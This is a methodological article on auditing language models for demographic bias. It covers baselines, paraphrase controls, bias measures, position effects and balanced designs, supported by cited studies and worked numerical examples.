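There seems to be no published audit that scores several models on the same cases against both a neutral prompt and a named group and shows a clear reversal in their ranking. The closest is *Small Changes, Big Impact*, in which Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 neutral résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of eight combinations of ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and gender (male or female). The models chose between each altered résumé and its neutral version, and in a separate test scored every résumé from 1 to 100.

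Tan and colleagues gave each model two bias scores, both from 0 to 1. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest group results. The deviation from ideal is the distance between the average over all groups and the result the researchers would expect from an unbiased model, such as winning half the comparisons with the neutral résumé.

| | Range between groups | Deviation from ideal |
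|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.120 (highest) | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.075 | 0.828 (highest) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.043 | 0.252 (lowest) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.031 (lowest) | 0.414 |

The two scores put different models at the top and bottom of the ranking. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between the scores is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The invented example gives reason to expect this kind of disagreement.

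It isn't a clean test, though, because the deviation is only partly a comparison with a neutral résumé: half of it comes from the scoring test, where ideally all 41 résumés for a job tie for the top score. A model that makes fine distinctions will produce few ties even if it favours no group. GPT-5-mini, which has the second-highest deviation, gave the average group a top score in only 6.5% of jobs when it scored without explaining its answer.

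The neutral résumé was also shorter, because Tan and colleagues left out the whole section on languages and interests. Almost any hobby or language suggests something about a person's background, so the omission is reasonable, but a model may pick the other versions simply because they contain more. Résumés for all four ethnic groups beat the neutral one on average. In occupations without a clear majority of men or women, the win rate was 64.8% for Chinese résumés, 60.8% for Caucasian, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian. About 95% of the total squared distance from 50% comes from the advantage that all four groups share, and 5% from differences between them.

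Adding a single line to a résumé can greatly change how often a model prefers it. When Tan and colleagues added only a list of languages, GPT-5-mini chose the résumé over the neutral one about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the languages. The 13-point gap between groups is evidence of ethnic bias, but the advantage all the groups have over the neutral résumé could be a reaction to ethnicity or just a preference for applicants who list their languages.

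### Whether a neutral prompt is neutral

A neutral baseline also assumes that a model makes no assumption about a person's group when the prompt doesn't state it. Suppose a model rates women 72 and men 68, and treats an unnamed applicant as a woman. Its neutral score is 72, so the contrast is 0 for women and −4 for men. A second model with the same ratings treats the unnamed applicant as a man, so the contrast is +4 for women and 0 for men. Both models rate women 72 and men 68, but the first appears to penalise men and the second to favour women. If the auditor tested only women against the neutral prompt, the first model would score 0 and the second 4. The dispatch audit could have this problem on race, because it compared only Black suspects with suspects of unstated race.

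Models differ in the kind of person they write about when a prompt leaves the details open. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), eight models wrote in German about a person whose gender the prompt didn't state. Four wrote mostly about women and four mostly about men, and Claude wrote about a woman 93% of the time. Three of the models matched the person's gender to the grammatical gender in the prompt about 80% of the time, so two equally neutral German wordings could produce different default genders.

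Image generators show a similar split. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) used prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly men. For "a person", about 94% of the people in OpenAI's images had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-type scale.

Unlike judging a résumé, though, these tasks require the model to invent a person. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) examined the personas that models produced when given an emotional experience with no details about the person. The personas were generic, with no gender, age or culture, but the models' responses were still closer to their responses for some groups than for others, such as people from Protestant Europe when the emotion was anger. A model can therefore respond as if it had a default person even when the persona it describes is generic.

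*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) found a similar pattern when four models judged how safe city streets looked. A model's answers with no assigned identity matched its answers as a man 94–97% of the time and its answers as a woman 74–94% of the time. The assigned identity was the observer's, so this is only indirect evidence about how a model imagines an applicant. In the résumé audit by Keita and colleagues, models usually couldn't tell the race of applicants with white cues. The models may have assumed nothing about race, or they may associate an ordinary American résumé with a white applicant, so that the cues didn't stand out.

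The group results can partly test whether a model scores the neutral prompt as if it described someone from the audited groups. If it does, the neutral score should be a weighted average of the group scores and fall between the lowest and highest. Model B's neutral score of 70 fits, since its group scores range from 69 to 72. Model A's neutral score is also 70, but it scores every group 64, so the neutral score can't be an average of the group scores. Either the average includes a group outside the audit, or Model A's score changes when any group cue is present, possibly just because the cue changes the text. A paraphrase control can help distinguish these explanations.

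Some tests have no natural neutral version to use as the baseline. Czarnowska and colleagues built their examples from templates such as "{Person} has friends", which have no original sentence, so they converted two measures that normally use the original sentence into pairwise ones.

### The privileged group or the population average

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, argues for using the privileged group as the baseline. The method changes a candidate's protected attributes, such as sex and race, to those of the privileged group, scores the candidate again, and subtracts the new score from the original. Barach objects to using the population mean because a decision that ignored protected attributes could still show a shift, just because the candidate's attributes differ from the average.

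Barach's own formula contradicts this. When the scoring system is linear, each attribute contributes *w*(*x* − β) to the shift, where *w* is the attribute's weight in the system, *x* is the candidate's value and β is the baseline's. If the system ignores the attribute, *w* is zero, so the attribute contributes nothing to the shift, whichever baseline the auditor uses.

A better argument for using one group as the baseline is that a population mean depends on who applies. Suppose a system adds 10 points for being a man. If half the applicants are men, the average bonus is 5 points, so men have a shift of +5 and women of −5. If 90% of the applicants are men, the average bonus is 9 points, and the shifts become +1 and −9, although the system hasn't changed. With men as the baseline, the shifts are 0 and −10 in both cases. This consistency is useful when auditing a live system, but matters less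 in an audit with matched sets, where every group has the same number of versions and the average depends only on which groups the auditor included.

The privileged baseline suits a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a member of the advantaged group would have got the job. But it gives the advantaged group a shift of zero by definition, so the 10 points always appear as a penalty for women and never as a bonus for men. One of Barach's results is therefore puzzling, because on American census data the privileged group had an average shift of +7.5 points and the disadvantaged group −8.0. These shifts look more like the result of a baseline somewhere between the two groups.

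Barach treats the group with the higher rate of favourable outcomes in the data as the privileged group. For language models, that may not be the group with more power in society. Only one of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured white names, and it also favoured men's names. If there are only two groups, switching the baseline reverses the sign of the contrast but doesn't change its size. Switching it when there are three or more groups can change the ranking, as it did for models B and C.

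### The baseline in American employment law

American regulators compare each group with the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rules that DCWP (2023), New York City's consumer and worker protection department, adopted for Local Law 144 use the same baseline for the impact ratio that auditors must calculate for each sex, race and ethnicity category. For tools that score applicants, auditors divide each category's scoring rate by that of the highest-scoring category, according to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*.

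This baseline suits a law about unequal treatment of groups, but it can't reveal a fault like model A's. If a system selects applicants less often when they state their race, but does so equally for every race, its impact ratio is still 1.

Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it can also change the ranking. Suppose one system selects 4% of white applicants and 2% of Black applicants, while another selects 60% and 50%. The first has the smaller gap (2 percentage points against 10) but the worse impact ratio (0.50 against 0.83). Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios exaggerate differences between low rates and understate differences between high ones, and that readers need the original rates to interpret the ratios.

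A small category can change every other group's impact ratio, because each group is compared with the one that has the highest rate. Under the New York rules, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, according to the National Law Review. The auditor must then justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Suppose a category with 1% of applicants has a selection rate of 60%, the next highest rate is 50% and the lowest is 42%. Leaving out the small category raises the lowest impact ratio from 42/60, or 0.70, to 42/50, or 0.84, which moves it from below the four-fifths threshold to above it. A matched audit of a language model does not need this exemption, because the auditor can create as many versions for a small group as for a large one.

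The city's rules have been in effect since 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. By October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had sent a proposal to rescind the federal guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not by itself change New York's formula, which the city's own rules define. But the city takes its categories from a workforce report that large employers must file with the EEOC, and the Trump administration is trying to end that requirement too, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

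### When no group is the most favoured

Selection rates and mean scores always produce a highest group unless there is a tie, but head-to-head comparisons may not. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* that group A can outrank group B in most comparisons, while B outranks C in most and C outranks A in most.

For example, suppose a model gives three white applicants scores of 2, 4 and 9, three Black applicants 1, 6 and 8, and three Hispanic applicants 3, 5 and 7. Each group has a mean of 5. If the higher score wins when two applicants are compared, white applicants win five of the nine possible pairings with Black applicants, Black applicants win five of nine with Hispanic applicants, and Hispanic applicants win five of nine with white applicants. An auditor whose model chooses between two candidates at a time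 should therefore report results for every pair of groups, because there may be no most favoured group to use as the baseline.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, recommend reporting each group's result separately with a confidence interval, instead of differences or ratios, and leaving experts in the field to decide which gaps matter. This approach doesn't require choosing a baseline. A language model audit should list the neutral prompt's result alongside the groups' results, so that readers can calculate any contrast they need.

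Separate intervals for each group's mean are less helpful for judging whether a difference between groups is due to chance. The versions in a matched set share the same work history, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between two groups is often known more precisely than either group's mean. The two intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is well established. Publishing the score for every version of every case lets readers choose their own baseline and still calculate the uncertainty correctly.

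## Checking that the model reacts to the group and not to any edit

Changing a group cue also changes the text, so the output of a model that is sensitive to any rewording will shift between groups even if the group itself has no effect. Ranking models by the size of these shifts can make such a model look more biased than a steadier one that does treat the groups differently. A neutral baseline has the same problem, because removing a cue is also an edit.

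*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reworded the sentences in existing bias tests by hand, keeping their meaning. Measured bias fell by as much as 81% on one task and rose by as much as 162% on another. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) gave 12 models BBQ's gender questions in nine formats that differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. One bias score for Llama2-13b moved by 34 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the ranking of the models changed with the format.

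Explicit labels cause a more specific distortion. American writers often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white, so "a white cartoonist" is a more unusual phrase than "a Black cartoonist". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that many models wrongly classified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences contained a white label. They suspect that the models were reacting to the unusual wording but did not test this directly.

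### Matching the size of the edit

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe a group edit as a compound treatment, because it bundles the group with the particular words that express it. Their remedy is a paraphrase control of the same size as the group edit. It has four steps:

1. Make the group edit, for instance by swapping every gendered word in a patient's description. Record the share of tokens it changes (tokens are the words and word fragments a model takes as input).
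2. Have another language model paraphrase the original, keeping the meaning and changing a similar share of tokens.
3. Give the audited model the original, the group edit and the paraphrase, and measure how far each edit moves the answer away from the original one.
4. Test whether the group edit moves the answers further than the paraphrase does.

One patient in Yang and colleagues' data was a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezed. Swapping her gender changed one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache was. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the share of tokens that the group edit changed. If it failed, the researchers generally kept the closest attempt that changed fewer tokens than the group edit.

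The group edit and the paraphrase it is compared with need to be similar in size, because larger rewordings change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens reversed 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% reversed 14%. A one-word change of gender would therefore seem to have too little effect if compared with a full rewrite, and a long group edit would seem to have too much if compared with a one-word paraphrase.

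### Measuring the shift

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. It misses changes in probability that are too small to change the answer. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the more likely answer, so the case doesn't count as a flip.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. Let P be the model's probabilities for each answer to the original prompt, Q its probabilities after the edit, and M the average of the two. Then

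JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two versions never get the same answer. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, M is 0.90 for yes and 0.10 for no. The two sums are 0.024 and 0.018, so the divergence is 0.021.

| Probability of yes | Answer flips | Divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
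| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

The flip rate counts only the smaller of these two shifts.

The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Log-odds have a sign, which lets an auditor estimate the direction of an effect with a regression. Yang and colleagues code each gender swap as *d* = +1 if it turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man, and fit

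Δ = β*d* + error

where Δ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after the control edit. With this coding, β is the average of Δ after reversing its sign for the swaps to male. If swapping to female lowers the log-odds by 0.6 and swapping to male raises them by 0.4, β is −0.5.

A model's sensitivity to edits in general raises its flip rate and divergence, because these measures ignore direction and erratic reactions add up. In a signed average, those reactions mostly cancel, which makes the estimate less precise but not larger. The control therefore matters most for bias scores that discard the sign within each matched set before averaging.

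### Two models that swap ranks

Suppose the warehouse firm tests two more models, D and E, which each score 200 résumés on a scale from 0 to 100 (the figures are invented). The auditor changes a white man's name to a Black man's in each résumé and, in a separate version, rewords one phrase. The table shows the typical size of the change in score, in points, calculated as the square root of the average squared change.

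| | Name changed | Phrase reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Model E | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

D ranks as more biased before the control and E after it. D is also unreliable, because an applicant's score depends heavily on the choice of phrase, and the firm should see this fault listed separately from bias.

Plain subtraction can remove too much, however. If a model's reaction to race is unrelated to its reaction to the edit, the two reinforce each other in some résumés and offset each other in others, so their squares add up rather than their sizes. The estimated effect of race is then √(6.0² − 5.5²) = 2.4 points for D and √(4.0² − 1.0²) = 3.9 for E. This ranks the models in the same order as subtraction does, but the two methods can disagree. If rewording moved D's scores by 4.0 points instead of 5.5, E would still be more biased under subtraction (3.0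 against 2.0), but D would be more biased using squares (4.5 against 3.9). An auditor should be wary of a change in ranking that appears under only one of these calculations.

### Medical questions

Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal in real models, though a weak one. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender was not medically relevant. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered each question in three forms: as originally written, with the patient's gender swapped, and with one sentence paraphrased.

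| Answers that changed | Gender swapped | Paraphrased | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points |
| 70-billion model | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points |

The smaller model looks twice as biased on the raw flip rate. If we subtract the control flip rate, the larger model ranks as more biased, and only its gender effect was distinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing (p = 0.04, against 0.27 for the smaller model). But the two models' adjusted rates differ by only 0.6 points, or five or six questions, so the data don't establish which model is more biased. Most of the apparent twofold gap in gender bias came from the smaller model's sensitivity to edits in general.

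The control also changed the conclusions of an earlier study. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported that changes of gender and writing style affected language models' treatment decisions more than clinicians'. Yang and colleagues repeated the part of the study about models, using 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. They tested four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colourful language) on three questions about care, using five measures. Of the 120 tests, 5 were significant after correction for multiple tests. All five concerned colourful language in the smaller model, and none of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant.

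A control that rejected every effect would produce the same result, so they also tested it on an obvious one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than with the paraphrase control. Adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

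### Effects that exceed the control

Yang and colleagues then tested for a subtler bias that they had reason to expect. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, from the Bias-in-Bios dataset and asked two Qwen3 models to identify each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect too consistent to be chance.

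That shift would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but the models' probabilities were rarely near 50%. Their log-odds varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The bias is real, but it would have little effect if someone used only the model's final answers.

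Which Qwen model ranks as more biased also depends on the measure. The 8-billion-parameter model has the larger regression coefficient in absolute value (−0.52 against −0.49) but the smaller excess flip rate (0.6 percentage points against 0.7). The measures disagree in the same way on a separate set of 1,724 biographies. Log-odds count a shift in full even when the model is nearly certain, while flip rate counts only shifts that change an answer. An auditor should choose between them based on how the firm will use the output.

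Zhang and colleagues used a simpler control, the word "standing". They inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in questions that asked a model to pick the least biased option, and measured the change in its accuracy (F1 score, from 0 to 1). "White" raised accuracy by 0.034 for DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner and 0.016 for GPT-5-mini, while "standing" lowered it by 0.006 and 0.036. Subtracting the effect of "standing" from that of "White" gives 0.040 for DeepSeek and 0.052 for GPT-5-mini, which reverses their order. Averaged over the five models in this test, "Black" raised accuracy by 0.102 and "standing" lowered it by 0.008. For Qwen3-235B, though, "standing" had a larger effect than either racial label.

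### DiscrimEval and its re-analysis

Anthropic's DiscrimEval shows how much results can depend on the control. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 questions about decisions such as granting a visa or approving a loan. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person described. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 questions for Claude 2.0. The reference profile was a 60-year-old white man. They chose white and male because those groups have historically been privileged, and 60 only because it was convenient for the statistics.

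Their discrimination score is the difference in log-odds from that profile, so a score of +1.0 means that a 50% chance of "yes" becomes 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues then rewrote the questions in six other styles, including an emotional one and one full of typing errors. The effects varied in size but kept the same direction. Rewriting every group's version this way tests whether a contrast persists across wordings, while a paraphrase control tests whether it is larger than the effect of an ordinary edit.

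Yang and colleagues also applied their control to Llama 3.1 models, using the same 70 questions. They compared 14 other profiles with the 60-year-old white man, changing one attribute at a time, and made a matched paraphrase for each of the 980 combinations of question and profile. The raw effects resembled Claude's. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score was +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for people aged 100. The four racial contrasts averaged +0.84 in that model and +0.20 in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the larger model looked about four times as biased on race. But none of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the paraphrase control in either model.

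This is only limited evidence against racial bias, because all the tests in the re-analysis used measures that ignore direction. The raw effects are signed averages, in which erratic reactions should mostly cancel. Paraphrasing could account for a score of +1.00 only if it raised the log-odds by a similar amount on average, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The result shows that changing someone's race disturbed the answers no more than rewording did, but it does not show whether changing race pushed them more consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues also did not test Claude 2.0, so the result may not apply to it.

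But a paraphrase can also shift the average. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a much weaker model. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference in the average probability of refusing treatment, but so did 18 of the 28 matched paraphrases. An auditor should therefore also compare signed averages with the control, by subtracting the paraphrase's signed shift from the group edit's in each case and testing whether the mean difference is zero. It isn't enough to find that both shifts are significant, because one may still be much larger than the other.

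### Objections to the control

Paraphrases can change the meaning. Colourful language added so many words to the description of the woman who sneezed that GPT-5.2 had to write a much longer paraphrase to match. The paraphrase included a detail she had not given, that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab". A doctor might reasonably respond to that detail, so such changes inflate the control and make real bias harder to detect. The risk is smaller for short edits. Of the 200 paraphrases for gender edits, 196 matched their targets, compared with 43 of the 196 for edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens.

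An auditor can have people check the paraphrases and can use more than one kind of control. For a name-based audit, the closest control is another name from the same group, because it changes the same part of the text in the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran used such controls, along with versions that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. An auditor can also reword the instructions and leave the description of the person unchanged. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) combined alternative wordings and layouts into 54 versions of a prompt. An auditor could check a fixed set like this once and use it for every model.

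The reworded versions must still be matched across groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, Black applicants' average rating appeared to fall to 3.01 out of 5, against 3.43 for white applicants. But in that part of the study, the Black names had ended up on weaker applications by accident. When they compared the same applications, the new wording barely changed the racial gap.

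Small samples are a more serious problem, since the re-analyses used 100 patients and 70 decision questions. Adding cases and using probabilities instead of final answers both help. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, divergence detected moderate effects almost every time in some conditions where flip rate hardly ever did. Flip rate is especially insensitive when nearly every answer is yes.

A result no larger than the control's doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. The auditor should find out how large a bias must be for the test to detect it, for example by adding a known bias to the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities to medical rankings, their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The auditor can also run an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance the largest bias that would count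 as negligible and testing whether the data rule out anything larger. For ratings of job applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran set this limit at 0.090 points on a five-point scale, the gap an earlier audit had reported, and their data ruled out a gap larger than 0.084.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate divergence and log-odds. For yes-or-no questions, the auditor can estimate these probabilities by repeating each question and counting the answers, using the same number of calls for the group edit and the paraphrase so that chance variation affects both alike. For longer answers, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect several responses to each of the original and edited prompts and convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how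 similar the original responses are to one another and to the edited ones, then shuffle the responses between the two prompts many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. An auditor can run this procedure on both the group edit and the paraphrase and compare the sizes of the two effects.

Someone with access to a model's internal workings can test it without editing the text. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes adjusting the model's internal representation of race instead. On a judicial task, signalling race through dialect sometimes showed bias in the opposite direction from signalling it with an explicit label. Two versions of the internal adjustment, derived from different datasets, never gave opposite directions. This makes the method promising, but a firm that buys access to a commercial model usually can't use it.

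## Balancing the order in which groups are presented

When one prompt lists several candidates, a position effect can look like a preference for whichever group the auditor always puts first.

Suppose a model has no racial preference but picks the first of two applicants with probability 0.5 + *b*. If the white applicant always comes first, it picks the white applicant with probability 0.5 + *b* and the Black applicant with probability 0.5 − *b*. The gap is 2*b*, so a model with *b* = 0.05 seems to favour white applicants by 10 percentage points.

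A model may also have a real preference. Let *g* be the amount that this preference adds to the white applicant's chance of selection.

| Order | Chance of picking the white applicant | Gap in favour of white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant first | 0.5 + *g* + *b* | 2*g* + 2*b* |
| Black applicant first | 0.5 + *g* − *b* | 2*g* − 2*b* |
| Each order half the time | 0.5 + *g* | 2*g* |

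Using both orders equally often cancels *b*. A fixed order can hide a bias as well as create one. A model with *g* = −0.05 and *b* = 0.05 favours Black applicants by 10 points, but shows no gap if the white applicant always comes first.

### How position effects differ between models

A fixed order can change the ranking of models because *b* varies so much between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models judge which of two answers to a question was better, showing each pair in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the answer shown first, which is the size of *b*. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

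Norman and colleagues did not measure demographic bias, and a model's position effect may differ for résumés. But if these values applied to an audit that always listed white applicants first, the order alone would create a gap of 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 38.4 for Qwen. Gemini could then have a real bias of 20 points and still rank as less biased than Qwen, even if Qwen had no real bias.

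Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest position biases, but both were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again.

Models can also differ in which position they favour. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models as judges of advertising in chatbot answers. Most leaned towards whichever answer was presented as version B, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards version A. A fixed order would therefore skew Llama's result in the opposite direction from most of the others.

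### First-listed candidates in hiring

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (PeerJ Computer Science, 2026), Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two résumés for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so men and women came first equally often. The models chose women 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second.

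These averages give a preference for women of *g* = 0.069 and a position effect of *b* = 0.135. If women had always come first, the gap in their favour would have been 2 × (0.069 + 0.135), or about 41 points. If men had always come first, it would have been 2 × (0.069 − 0.135), or about −13 points, and the audit would have reported a bias towards men.

Labels can have a similar effect. When Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B", which hid gender from the models, they chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. That would look like a 4.6-point preference for men, but the gap disappeared when he alternated the labels between men and women. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found that one résumé-ranking model seemed to prefer the first résumé largely because that résumé always had the label "A".

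The size of the position effect also depends on the kind of decision. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested 20 models on 24 kinds of choice between two people. The models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when being chosen was good for that person, as with a promotion or a mortgage. Order had much less effect or none when being chosen was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction. An auditor therefore can't measure *b* on hiring decisions and assume it applies to layoffs.

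### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

Having the model rate each applicant in a separate prompt avoids position effects, because there is no list. It may also change the demographic result. When the models in Rozado's hiring paper rated the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, women's ratings were only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and the difference was not significant for any single model. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a selection, because the model cannot rate the candidates as equal.

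*FairFund-Bench* found that the direction of bias could also change. When 14 models rated requests for financial aid one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, though that could be chance, and there was no clear difference between Black and white claimants. The benchmark rotates the order in which groups are listed, so a simple advantage for being listed first does not explain the reversal.

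Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They gave five models applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated one application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications, in a total of 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests. The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each field and format. None of these 36 contrasts was significant after correction for the number of tests.

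Some of the contrasts suggested a bias. Before the correction, Black job applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). This difference is in the same direction as the *FairFund-Bench* result and about half the size.

When the models ranked candidates, position in the list had a larger estimated effect than any demographic group. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. But the interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.167 to +0.057, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not establish that position matters more. Their position estimate also pools the five models, so it doesn't show whether a fixed order would have changed how the models rank by bias.

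They also ran the original aid requests on their own five models. Ratings favoured Black claimants by 0.193 points, and Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places behind white ones. Both results are in the same direction as the originals, but both intervals include zero, so the replication neither confirms nor refutes the reversal.

After collecting more rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 places for Black job applicants, which is less than the 0.067 places that Asian claimants lost in *FairFund-Bench*. Their lending and medical rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

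One possible reason for the disagreement is that Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas the ranking prompt in *FairFund-Bench* did not offer them and tied answers counted as invalid. Adding those answers back changed the gap for Asian claimants only from 0.067 places to 0.065, so excluding the ties did not cause the gap. The prompt could still have led a model to rank claimants it would otherwise have tied. Neither study tested this by running the same requests with and without the option to tie.

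The evidence is also too weak to show whether the choice of format changes the models' ranking. The table gives the hiring contrast between Black and white applicants for each model in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, in standard deviations with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean the model favoured Black applicants.

| | Rated one at a time | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.07 (+0.01 to +0.13) | −0.01 (−0.10 to +0.08) |
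| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.04 (−0.01 to +0.10) | +0.06 (−0.20 to +0.32) |
| Kimi K3 | +0.04 (+0.01 to +0.07) | 0.00 (−0.10 to +0.11) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.03 (0.00 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.25 to +0.32) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.01 (−0.04 to +0.02) | +0.01 (−0.09 to +0.10) |

Terra has the largest contrast when rating and Sonnet when ranking, but every interval in the second column includes zero, so they all overlap. Until there is better evidence, the auditor should use the format that the firm will use, because a firm that scores applicants separately learns little from a ranking test, and vice versa.

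### Setting up a balanced comparison

Four groups can appear in 24 different orders, but four orders are enough to put every group in every position once. Such an arrangement is a Latin square:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White man | White woman | Black woman | Black man |
| Prompt 2 | White woman | Black man | White man | Black woman |
| Prompt 3 | Black man | Black woman | White woman | White man |
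| Prompt 4 | Black woman | White man | Black man | White woman |

Any advantage from being listed first now helps all four groups equally. This design is a Williams square, in which each group also comes immediately before each of the others exactly once. The auditor could instead start with one order and move the first candidate to the end each time. That also balances the positions, but if the white man starts immediately before the white woman, he comes immediately before her in three of the four prompts.

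Neighbours matter because a model's judgement of one candidate may affect its judgement of the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 30 research proposals in a single prompt, which was repeated with the proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about half of this gap could arise without influence between neighbours, because each acceptance leaves one fewer acceptable proposal among the remaining 29. The rest suggests that the model was partly reacting to its previous decision.

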